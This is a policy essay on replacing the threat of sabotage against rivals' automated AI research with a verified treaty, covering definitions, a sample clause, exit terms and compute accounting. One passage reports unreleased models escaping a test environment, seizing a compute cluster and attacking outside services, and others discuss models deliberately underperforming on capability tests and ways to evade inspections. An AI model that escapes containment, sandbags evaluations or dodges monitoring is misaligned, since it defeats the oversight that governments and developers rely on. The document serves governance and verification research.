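# Replacing the threat of sabotage with a verified agreement not to run fully automated AI research

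## The red line on automated AI research and the threat behind it

In fully automated AI research and development, AI systems choose the experiments, run them and interpret the results without human direction. Several leading AI companies have made this an explicit goal, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found in August 2026 that the evidence points to rapid progress toward it. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing such work. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin (2026) describes self-improving AI as a once-abstract risk now at the center of public debate, but he thinks the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

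Some strategists had treated this as a military matter for longer. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper predicted that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task). It named fully automated AI research as a specific activity worth deterring.

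A negotiated agreement might achieve some of what the threat of sabotage does, with less danger. Each party would promise not to run fully automated AI research and let the others check this by declaring its chips and laboratories, accounting for what the chips did, and admitting inspectors. Whether states can replace the threat with such a promise depends heavily on what the checks could show, which in turn depends on what exactly the parties fear.

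### What a recursion is

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use the term "intelligence recursion", or just "recursion", for fully autonomous AI research and development, which many other writers call "recursive self-improvement". They distinguish it from the AI-assisted research that laboratories already do, in which a model may write nearly all the code and propose experiments but people still direct the work. In a recursion, a population of AI systems also directs the work and produces the next generation of AI systems, which can then design their own successors.

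An "intelligence explosion" is the runaway growth in capability that might follow from fully automated AI research if each generation of AI speeds up the next and the gains do not soon level off. Nobody knows how to predict whether this would happen, so a government cannot usefully promise to avoid it. That is one reason to draw the red line at the research itself, which a government can promise not to carry out.

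Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine a developer with a single AI system that does world-class AI research on its own, at 100 times the pace of a human. If the developer made 10,000 copies, they would supply the labor of a million human researchers and work around the clock. The three assume that AI progress would speed up only tenfold overall, rather than a millionfold, but that would still fit a decade of progress into a year.

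The tenfold speedup is an assumption with no derivation behind it. The speedup should surely be much smaller than the increase in labor, since experiments take chips and time however many researchers are waiting for the results, and researchers who work in parallel duplicate one another's work. Suppose the human field consisted of 10,000 people as good as the AI. The copies would multiply total labor by about 100, and a tenfold speedup would mean that the pace of progress grows with the square root of labor. If it grew only with the cube root, the speedup would still be between four and five. Progress would therefore still accelerate considerably under fairly pessimistic guesses about diminishing returns, but not if there were a hard bottleneck. IFP takes that possibility seriously and says full automation might only continue the present trend, for instance if data ran short, or if gains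 in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics, did not carry over to messier tasks.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with published specialists and people at frontier laboratories, reports that researchers remain divided on the risks, the timing and even the possibility of recursive improvement. Some company leaders expect a great deal from it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of the deterrence strategy, quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on what it would mean to do a decade's research in a year or a month.

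For anyone designing an agreement, the tenfold figure is useful mainly for estimating how quickly inspectors would need to detect a violation. At that rate, five weeks of forbidden work yield about a year of ordinary progress. Even a competent inspector who came once a year could find that a decade of progress had already been made.

### Dominance and loss of control

The first fear is that the recursion works and a rival controls the result. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even find a way around other countries' nuclear deterrents. Their argument depends less on any particular weapon than on how fast such a state could invent and field the next one. Rivals could not safely rely on assurances of peaceful intent. In their example, an American pledge to use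 superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of the strategy, doubt that any state could gain so decisive a lead, given that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would make a lead of a few months matter more. The arithmetic supports this if one grants the illustration's tenfold speedup, since a leader that starts a recursion six months before its rival can would make five years of progress before the rival starts. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has similarly written in public that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage." Such statements give a government some reason to plan for the possibility even if it thinks the companies are probably wrong.

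The second fear is that the recursion works and nobody controls the result. People would give AI systems wide license to design their successors, with very little supervision, and a flaw in one generation could pass into the next before anyone noticed. Today's models already cause trouble of this general kind. IFP recounts an incident in July 2026 in which several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. IFP worries that such incidents will become more likely and more harmful if models improve much faster than the systems for monitoring them. Allies and enemies share this fear because a system that escaped its makers would threaten them all.

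The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, which introduces the strategy, argues that a state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it and endanger its rivals, or lose control of it and endanger every state. Rivals have reason to stop the project in both cases.

The two fears give a government different reasons to sign an agreement. A government that fears dominance worries about other countries' automated AI research. If that were its only fear, it would prefer an agreement that bound every country but itself, and it would be tempted to cheat once it thought it could do so undetected. A government that fears losing control of AI also worries about its own laboratories, so it has a reason to comply even when no one is checking. The more governments worry about loss of control, the less the agreement depends on inspections. It would be unwise to design the inspections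 on the assumption that governments have this worry, because each side has to plan for a rival that fears only dominance.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that these fears will lead capable states to disable a rival's bid for AI dominance before it succeeds, and that leaders who foresee this may decide not to make the bid. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side refrains from striking first because it fears retaliation.

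Hendrycks and Khoja arrange the possible responses as a ladder of increasing severity: espionage, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centers, and finally hostilities that extend beyond AI. A state that objects to a rival's project can start low to show its displeasure and keep the harsher measures in reserve. In their view, if the rival ignores the early steps, refuses to negotiate and fortifies its project, other states learn something about its intentions before they have to consider anything drastic.

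The nuclear comparison can mislead because nuclear deterrence works by retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM works by sabotage beforehand. Hendrycks and Khoja liken MAIM to American preemption against Iran's nuclear program, and add that the deterrent does not require the victim to learn who the saboteur was. The strategy's proponents have not always made this distinction between retaliation and preemption. In their TIME op-ed, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they urged the United States to make clear that any destabilizing AI project by a rival "will provoke retaliation", and to expand its capacity for cyberattacks accordingly.

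MAIM is also partly a forecast of what states will do anyway, and partly a set of recommendations meant to make that situation less dangerous. The recommendations are agreed protocols for escalation, data centers built far from cities so that a strike would be less likely to start a wider war, and more openness about how each side is using its AI infrastructure. Someone could accept the forecast but think the recommendations inadequate, or want some of the recommendations even while doubting the forecast.

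A threat of sabotage needs a red line, an act that a state says it will respond to. Several critics objected that MAIM had none. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the red line is recursion. They argue that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were engineering the next generation entirely on its own. They concede that a threshold such as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) would mean too little to shape anyone's expectations, but they deny that deterrence needs a precise line fixed in advance. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold.

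That defense is reasonable for a threat, because the state that makes the threat also judges whether someone has crossed the line, and some doubt about its judgment may make others more careful. It is much weaker for an agreement, because inspectors have to know what they are looking for and two governments that distrust each other have to accept the same finding. A vague threat might adequately deter an "almost automated" laboratory, where a few people approve whatever the machines propose, but inspectors might find it nearly impossible to judge whether that laboratory had broken a vague treaty.

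### The agreement inside the threat

*Superintelligence Strategy* is mostly about deterrence, but it already contains several pieces of an agreement. It observes that a state able to sabotage a rival's project can use that ability as leverage to demand inspections, so that it need not rely on spies alone to decide whether an attack is justified. The inspecting state gets better information, and its rival lowers the chance of an attack on a data center that only runs ordinary consumer services. Critics dispute whether threats produce such openness.

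An inspector who sees enough to judge a laboratory may also see enough to copy its work. The authors suggest using an AI system as the inspector. It would examine code and commands on site and send out only a short report, or only whether the facility is complying, so that trade secrets and classified material stay inside. They call the idea speculative. Even if it worked, both governments would have to trust the system, and its findings would cover only the sites it had been allowed to enter. The authors also raise the possibility of a joint off-switch, which would give more than one state the means to halt a project. A party that saw a violation could then stop the machines under the agreement, without sending anyone to attack them.

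To keep AI chips away from terrorists and smugglers, the strategy also recommends detailed records of chip ownership, physical inspections of data centers, and round-the-clock monitoring with tamper-evident cameras. A treaty inspector would want much the same measures.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang support a red line backed by threats, but they dismiss voluntary moratoria, under which the major powers would halt AI development either at once or when tests revealed a hazardous capability, such as skill at hacking. They object that militaries want those capabilities, so a dangerous test result would be as likely to encourage a government as to stop it. They don't think a treaty would help either. Without verification it would be "toothless", because each side would suspect the other of working in secret and would carry on itself. They also expect that, without the threat of force behind the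 treaty, states would renege and some would pursue a recursion.

Verification answers only the part of this case that rests on suspicion of secret work. It does not reduce the military appetite for dangerous capabilities or settle what happens after an inspector reports a breach. Hendrycks and Khoja later put the condition more constructively, arguing that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt without a robust way to "detect and deny" violations. In their account, deterrence provides the basis for enforceable agreements, and verification could in time supplement spying and sabotage. They do not expect the threat of sabotage to disappear once inspections begin.

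Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) start from a treaty rather than a threat in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. (Abecassis is also one of MAIM's critics.) They build their proposed halt around verification because the parties would not trust each other. They would cap the computation used to train a model, track AI chips and verify their use, and prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence or would undermine verification. They believe this would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but say that the political will does not exist and that advances in AI could weaken the scheme.

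A ban on fully automated AI research alone would restrict laboratories less than a cap on training would. They could go on training larger models and using AI assistants as long as people directed the research, so a government might find the ban easier to sign. But it would probably be harder to verify. A training cap sets a numerical limit, while under the narrower ban, permitted and forbidden work would use the same chips and buildings, and often the same code, and would differ in who decides what to do next. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could verify limits on research in general, but leaves open where the boundary of the forbidden category should be.

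To replace the threat, verification would have to satisfy a government that assumes its rival may be lying. It would have to show that people still direct the research in the rival's declared laboratories, and give good grounds for believing that no other laboratory is doing the forbidden work. It would also have to detect a breach quickly, because research at ten times the ordinary pace would make five years of progress in six months.

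## What each side would promise

The promise not to run fully automated AI research has to cover companies as well as ministries, since private companies run many of the leading laboratories. Most of the difficulty is in defining what the promise forbids. A definition based on whether people direct the work would have been easy to apply a few years ago, when no laboratory was close to fully automating its research.

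### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives the most detailed figures from inside a frontier company. In May 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

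In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents came closer to directing research than they do when they only write code. The company asked a group of Claude agents (copies of the model that plan and carry out tasks on their own) to work on an open problem in AI safety, which is how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, so it is weak evidence that agents can improve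 a frontier system. It is better evidence about the division of labor between people and agents, because the only meaningful thing people did was set the direction.

Anthropic also tested whether its models could take over some of the work of directing research. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. Using only detours favored the models. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, that Claude preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. People apparently still had better judgment, though their lead might not last.

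*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives more recent figures. Anthropic estimates that by August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work and at least collaborated on more than 90%. An AI system leads when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. According to the paper, a person can do all of this without understanding the output. It also cites the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, who wrote in July that the company was pushing toward a stage at which Claude starts most of the agents itself and people step in only for exceptions.

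An inspector would struggle to tell that stage from the fully automated research a treaty would forbid. Negotiators would therefore have to allow practices very close to fully automated research or make companies give some of them up.

### Four ways to define the forbidden act

The most direct definition requires people to choose the directions of research and approve the important runs. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of scientists' meetings, took this approach in a 2024 statement that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance." An inspector could check who proposed an experiment, who approved it and how long the approval took, and could then question those people. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), by Chan and colleagues, proposes tracking how human researchers spend their time and surveying them on AI's role in high-stakes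 decisions, such as those about research priorities and training runs.

The easiest way to comply in name only is to employ someone to press "approve." Bodkin and colleagues consider approval without understanding meaningless, and propose oral examinations to expose it. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research and question the team responsible, who could not use AI to compose their answers. A team that could not explain its work would have to stop releasing anything built on that work until it could. If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of catching at least one, since the chance that all 17 pass is 0.75 to the 17th power, or under 1%. If only one in 20 would fail, the auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance.

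These audits would work better on a company whose staff have gradually stopped paying attention than on a hostile government, because people can understand a research program without directing it. A scientist could study the machines' plan until she could defend it to any examiner, even if she had chosen no part of it. Failing an audit would be strong evidence that nobody was directing the work, but passing would be much weaker evidence that somebody was.

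A definition by scale would cap the number of AI agents doing research or the computing power they direct. Bodkin and colleagues mention a proposal of this kind for American regulation, by Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project. It would cap the computing power used for AI capabilities research and make developers wait before using a new model for AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge who made a decision. Capping the number of agents would be nearly useless, since one agent can start a hundred others or run ten times faster on better hardware.

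A party could get around a computing cap by reporting its research agents as customer service, which runs on the same chips. It could also assign a human "director" to each cluster and claim that AI directed none of the computing. A cap on AI-directed computing would therefore still need the human-role test. A cap on all research computing would not need the test, but it would also restrict human scientists.

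Negotiators could instead ban parties from having a model that can do the research by itself. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that limits on capability might capture the danger more accurately than limits on computing, but notes that nobody has defined capability levels in a way that withstands deliberate gaming. If an inspector tested a model, the party could hand over a weakened version, train the model to do badly on the tests, or withhold the tools and instructions that make it effective. An honest result could also go out of date. Scher and colleagues warn that new prompting methods might make an old model perform much better with no further training.

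A ban on models that can automate AI research would have been most useful before any existed. Scher and colleagues want to halt development before anyone trains a model that can substantially automate this research, because afterwards governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as what they train. According to Anthropic's evidence, models that can do a large part of the work already exist. Governments would therefore have to make companies withdraw their best models or rely on the gap between partial and full automation, which nobody can measure well.

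The fourth option is to limit the pace of progress itself. This has some appeal because rivals fear rapid progress most, and outsiders already measure it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change coming in April 2024. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Under such a limit, inspectors would have had to treat it as a possible breach, although new training methods may well explain it. A party that did break the limit could keep its best models unreleased, so that no public index would include them.

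There is also no accepted way to convert automation into the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's staff guessed that the company's Mythos Preview model multiplied their output by about four, and the company estimated that doubling overall AI progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that estimate. It suggests that progress would double if researchers worked about five times faster, and that the AI Futures Project's model would put the figure at around eight. Suppose progress grows as a fixed power of the speed of research labor. A genuine fourfold speedup would then raise the pace of progress by about 30% on Anthropic's figure and about 80% on Redwood's. If a treaty allowed a 50% increase, the two sides could disagree about whether a laboratory had broken it even if they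 agreed on every fact about the laboratory.

The human role is the best of the four definitions because it is based on what makes the research dangerous to everyone, and a limit on computing makes it easier to check. Capability tests and measures of pace are better used as warning signs that entitle inspectors to ask questions, because a party can fail either one innocently by having a good idea.

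### A specimen clause

The text below is an illustration. No government has proposed it, and its numbers are placeholders. An H100-hour is the work of one Nvidia H100 chip, or its equivalent, for one hour.

As an illustration, each party could promise not to carry out fully automated AI research or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to do so. The agreement would define this as work to improve the design, training or general capability of AI models that uses more than 16 H100-equivalents and that people do not direct. People would count as directing the work only if named individuals chose the research question before the work started and approved every training run of a successor model before it started. These individuals would also have to decide what the results mean and what to do next at least once every 20,000 H100-hours used by the AI systems and their experiments, not counting approved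 training runs. They would have to be able to explain all these choices to an inspector without help from an AI system. No party could divide a project to avoid these limits, and the party responsible for a project would have to show that people direct it.

The floor in paragraph 2 keeps hobbyists out of the treaty. Bodkin and colleagues note that an open-source project already runs automated research loops on a single graphics chip, with no human review of the intermediate steps. Without a floor, a student could put a country in breach. The figure of 16 H100-equivalents comes from Scher and colleagues, who would require any larger cluster to be in a declared facility and who put the cost of 16 such chips at about $500,000 in 2025. The floor leaves a gap, since a small automated project might discover a method that a large laboratory could then use.

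The agreement would clearly allow coding assistants that work under human direction. A researcher picks a problem, asks the assistant to write and test the code, and decides what to try next. This would be allowed even if the AI wrote every line. On this reading, the agreement would allow most of what Anthropic described in June, and an inspector would have little reason to spend time on it.

The hard case is a laboratory where 1,000 agents run experiments overnight and a person reviews the results in the morning. If each agent and its experiments occupy one H100-equivalent for 12 hours, the night's work uses 12,000 H100-hours, which is within the limit. The laboratory complies if a person set the question in the evening and truly decides what happens next. But a single reviewer with two hours has about seven seconds per agent. The reviewer will read a summary, probably written by an AI,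 and may choose from options that the AI has laid out.

A reviewer who approves an AI's recommendations can still be directing the research if they sometimes reject one, can look at the underlying results and can explain why one path is better. An inspector might reasonably ask how often the reviewer rejects a recommendation. A reviewer who has accepted every recommendation for six months is probably not directing anything, although the machines might have been right each time, and a dishonest laboratory could stage a few rejections. Two governments that distrust each other would interpret the same record differently. They would need to agree on a set of worked examples before signing, because a general phrase such as "meaningful review" would leave them arguing about what counts as direction at the first inspection.

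In the worst case, 10,000 agents spend a week designing a successor, and an official signs off only at the end. At one H100-equivalent each, the agents reach the limit of 20,000 H100-hours in two hours. By the end of the week they have used 1.68 million, 84 times the limit. An inspector with reliable records of chip use and approvals could establish this breach without assessing anyone's understanding, which is the main reason to add a numerical limit to the human test. If the laboratory instead produces a sham decision every two hours, its recorded chip use stays within the limit, and inspectors would have to rely on interviews and internal records to show a breach.

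The clause would also let a few dozen capable people direct those 10,000 agents, making real decisions around the clock, which many governments would dislike. Anthropic describes a similar future, in which people still set research directions and judge results while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. A government that mainly fears losing control of AI might accept that, but one that fears a rival's dominance would not, because the rival could do research much faster without breaking its promise. Reassuring that government would require a cap on total research computing, whoever directs it, and the party with more chips would probably resist one.

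The clause would also cover automated safety research, which the agents in Anthropic's April experiment were doing and which some developers hope to expand greatly. A general exemption for this work would be easy to exploit, since a better way to train a strong model under weak supervision may also be a way to train a more capable one. Allowing only safety projects that both sides can watch would be safer.

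Another objection is to the numbers. Bodkin and colleagues quote a researcher from an interview study by Field, Douglas and Krueger, who said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less closely it matches the abstract risk of an intelligence explosion. That is true of 20,000 H100-hours, which corresponds to no known point of danger, but the figure has the advantage that both parties could compute it.

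### What others have proposed

Anthropic expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause frontier AI development if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions. This conditional offer goes further than a ban on automated research because it covers frontier development as a whole, but it only describes what the company expects to do and binds no government. Anthropic acknowledges that a credible pause needs rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it doesn't propose any. The offer requires little of the company today because nobody has built the verification it depends on. If governments built that verification, the offer would become a real test of Anthropic's intentions.

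Civil society groups have asked governments to act first. The *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued by CeSIA, The Future Society, and AI Safety Connect on September 24 during the UN General Assembly, urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement until it can be done safely. It objects that companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits. It asks governments to use those limits to establish a common threshold, verified by outsiders, and to give an independent authority power over systems that companies use only internally. It also welcomes a call made the same week by more than 27 heads of state and government for AI to remain under human control.

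CeSIA, The Future Society, and AI Safety Connect leave the threshold to negotiation, which is sensible in a statement meant to attract signatures. But the starting point for that negotiation matters. Bodkin and colleagues observe that the conditions under which companies have so far promised to pause mostly concern technical qualities of their models, such as dangerous capabilities. Governments that started from those conditions would probably end up with a capability definition, which can be gamed.

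The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is much broader and much more exact. It sets limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Parties could not train any model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, they would have to submit their code and data in advance, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Below 10^22, they could train freely. Further training of models that already existed when the treaty began would have a separate limit of 10^23. These limits are low compared with the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which is about three times the main limit.

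Caps on training computation become less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. After three years at that rate, a model trained at the cap would match one that takes 27 times as much computation today. The researchers would therefore also restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them. A technical body would sort restricted research into work that governments must monitor and work they must prohibit. Parties could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited kind. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

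These rules apply equally to research done by people and by machines. They would allow 10,000 unsupervised agents to work on drug discovery, but a professor could break the treaty by working out a much more efficient training method on paper. The drafters therefore don't have to decide what counts as human direction, but they ask governments to suppress a good deal of ordinary science and to check what thousands of scientists are working on.

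They don't entirely avoid the verification problem of the narrower ban either. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify whether someone is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing dangerous research. They could treat this weakness as manageable because, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable of doing research that mattered much. Anthropic's April 2026 experiment makes that assumption less safe.

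The training cap does give inspectors a second chance to detect banned research. A party whose unsupervised agents find a better algorithm gains little until it uses the algorithm in a model, and for a frontier model this has so far meant a large training run. Inspectors who missed the research might still notice the run. A narrow agreement could get some of this protection by requiring prior notice of large training runs instead of capping them, and it would still burden the parties much less than the full treaty.

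### The promise not to sabotage

A government that gave up automated research would want the other side to do the same, and it would also want some assurance that nobody would attack its data centers while it complied. Otherwise it could keep the agreement and still lose a facility to a nervous rival. The promise might read: "No Party shall disable, damage or corrupt the chips, data centers, models or research of a Party that is complying with this agreement."

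The value of this promise depends largely on who decides whether a party "is complying." If each government judges for itself, the promise adds little to the existing standoff, in which each side would presumably attack only when it thought an attack was justified. If the parties must judge together, the accused party can block a finding that it broke the agreement.

Scher and colleagues lean strongly toward letting each government judge violations for itself. Under their draft, a party with credible evidence of prohibited work toward superintelligence could take "protective actions," ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. It should try sanctions and other milder steps first unless time is short. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and the other parties would agree not to retaliate against a measured action. An Executive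 Council would review the attack afterward and could call for sanctions if it found the attack unjustified. But the council would initially consist of the United States and China and would act by consensus, so either could veto a finding against itself.

The article on protective actions contains no separate promise to leave a compliant party alone. Such a party has some implied protection, because the draft permits force only to prevent superintelligence and lets parties complain of misuse. The draft therefore regulates the threat of sabotage but leaves it available to any party that thinks it has the evidence. Scher and colleagues do this on purpose because they regard deterrence as central to the agreement and think that clear terms make deterrence more effective.

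An agreement meant to replace the threat of sabotage could make restraint the default. The parties would give up sabotage unless a joint body found a breach or the accused party failed to allow an inspection by a fixed deadline. The deadline matters more than the finding, because an accused government can argue for months about what its researchers were doing, but it is fairly obvious whether it has let inspectors in.

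The deadline would have to be short. In the draft treaty an accused party has five days to explain itself, and must admit inspectors within 24 hours once the council orders an inspection. Even if the council decided instantly, those six days would yield two months of ordinary progress at the tenfold speedup that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang assumed. A government might tolerate that, but it probably would not hold back through a three-month inquiry.

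Spying complicates the promise further. Scher and colleagues would let parties keep monitoring one another by satellite, signals intelligence and cyber means, much as arms-control treaties have long protected some remote surveillance. But an intruder who can read a data center's records may also be able to wreck it, and the victim cannot easily tell whether the intruder came to spy or to sabotage. A workable promise would therefore ban altering or disabling a system but tolerate some intrusions that only collect information. It could not credibly ban preparations for sabotage, because neither side could verify that the other had made none, so some of the threat would remain however the promise was worded.

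### Duration and exit

Past treaties offer limited guidance on when a ban should end. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that set specific conditions for ending the treaty as a whole. They mostly cover how a dissatisfied member may leave. A common clause lets a country withdraw when "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests, which the country largely judges for itself. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing the risk of attacks by terrorists and rogue states. When North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, many other members refused to recognize its withdrawal.

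Finke recommends a five-year agreement to limit AI, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not accept those conditions by the end of that period, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have unlimited duration, with a review every three years. Restrictions might be lifted once AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) had a record of success over several years, experts agreed that its methods work, and governments had strong controls against misuse. If negotiations deadlock, a state that expects to win a renewed race benefits from Finke's design, because it can refuse every proposal until the agreement ends. The draft treaty instead favors a state that benefits from the freeze, which could block changes for as long as it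 likes.

They also differ on how easily a single country may leave. Finke suggests four months' notice, in case a country outside the agreement begins building a data center large enough to rival the leaders. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when the work began could be free to respond by the time the data center was finished. Finke would not recommend a withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up in this way.

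This reasoning fits the computing cap Finke designed it for. It fits a ban on automated research less well, because a member preparing to leave may have nothing to build. That member could spend the notice period lawfully assembling chips and agents for human-directed work, then remove the human directors on the day the ban lapsed. Four months' notice would give the others a useful warning but would not delay the automated research. The same could happen at a fixed expiry date. Finke notes that developers who expect an agreement to lapse may use its last months to prepare.

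Scher and colleagues address this by making withdrawal difficult. A departing country would give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Other parties could still use force against it afterward if it worked toward superintelligence. Losing this hardware would greatly slow a country that obeyed the exit terms, but a government determined to leave has an obvious reason to ignore them. The terms could also deter governments from joining, since a country that must surrender its AI industry to leave has practically promised to stay forever. Finke expects more violations of a treaty that leaves its members too little sovereignty.

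A compromise would require a party that leaves the agreement to accept continued inspection for about a year, and would free the others from the ban on the day it leaves. The rules themselves would give the departing party no head start, although it might still have one if it had prepared in advance. It would also keep its chips, so these terms would be less demanding than having to surrender them.

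The parties could also relax the ban in steps. Finke envisions gradual increases in a training cap, and the parties could similarly adjust the specimen clause's limit of 20,000 H100-hours between human decisions. They might double this limit after a year without serious incidents, or halve it if new models made each hour of computing more productive. The draft treaty offers a model for urgent changes. The head of its technical body could change a threshold at once when delay would pose a security risk, and the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

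## Declarations and compute accounting

Inspectors checking who directs a laboratory's research would probably begin by counting its chips, because chips take up space and use electricity, whereas algorithms and data fit on a drive. Each party would declare which chips it has and what they did, and the others would check that the declaration is accurate and complete. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give a detailed plan for this in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They warn that a cheater needs to beat only the weakest check, so a perfect record of every declared job does little good if a party can leave jobs out. Finding secret data centers requires other methods, because compute accounting covers only the sites inspectors know about.

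### From the factory to the log

Counting chips would begin with the manufacturers. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, and AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that governments require the leading ones to hand over their production and sales records. Inspectors would compare the totals with the chips that the parties declare. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites. The records would have to be very good. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-center chips in 2023, so losing track of 1% of them would leave almost 40,000 missing. To keep the count current, Baker and colleagues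 propose that inspectors check the location and ownership of random samples of chips, from manufacture to destruction.

Each party would next list its sites, the chips at each one and the organizations that use them. Baker and colleagues consider this the less sensitive part of a declaration, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Information about what the chips did is far more sensitive, because checking it can require a company's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The check would run inside a computing cluster that both sides had physically secured, and the cluster would release little more than the result.

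Inspectors would then confirm that the chips are at their declared locations. They can visit to count the chips and install cameras that show whether anyone moves them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such methods, rates on-site inspection as deployable now, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. A chip could also report its own location by signing replies to servers in known places, since a fast reply shows that the chip is nearby. Scher and Thiergart think this would require new chips or an added processor, with better protection for the secret key that signs the replies, because anyone who extracted the key could use it to sign replies from somewhere else.

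The site would also keep a log of the jobs its chips ran. The operator writes this log, so inspectors need a way to stop the operator from changing entries later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway between the data center and the outside world that computes a hash of all the data passing through. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors would keep the fingerprints without being able to read the data. They could later pick a fingerprint and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

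The gateway would make it harder to get the results of hidden work out of the building, but it would not stop the work itself. It should be much better at preventing the theft of a trained model, which is an enormous file, than of a better training method, which an employee could remember.

Next, inspectors would draw random entries from the log and run the same work again on chips they trust. If an entry shows that a model answered a customer, they would give that model the same request and compare the answers. Even correct runs often differ slightly because of rounding. *DiFR* (2025) handles this by using the same random seed for both runs and comparing each token (a word or part of a word) with the prediction of a trusted copy of the model. In tests, 300 tokens of output or fewer were enough for the method to detect almost always that someone had swapped in a version of the model with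 its numbers rounded to four bits. This version needs less computing, so an operator who declares the full model but serves the rounded one has chips left over for other work.

Inspectors need to check only a manageable number of log entries. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of entries are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false entry, however many entries there are. But sampling the log can't reveal work that nobody logged, so inspectors also need an independent figure for how much work the chips could have done.

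### Balancing the account

In compute accounting, inspectors compare that figure with everything the operator has declared:

> available chip-hours = declared training + declared experiments + declared service to users + idle time + unexplained remainder

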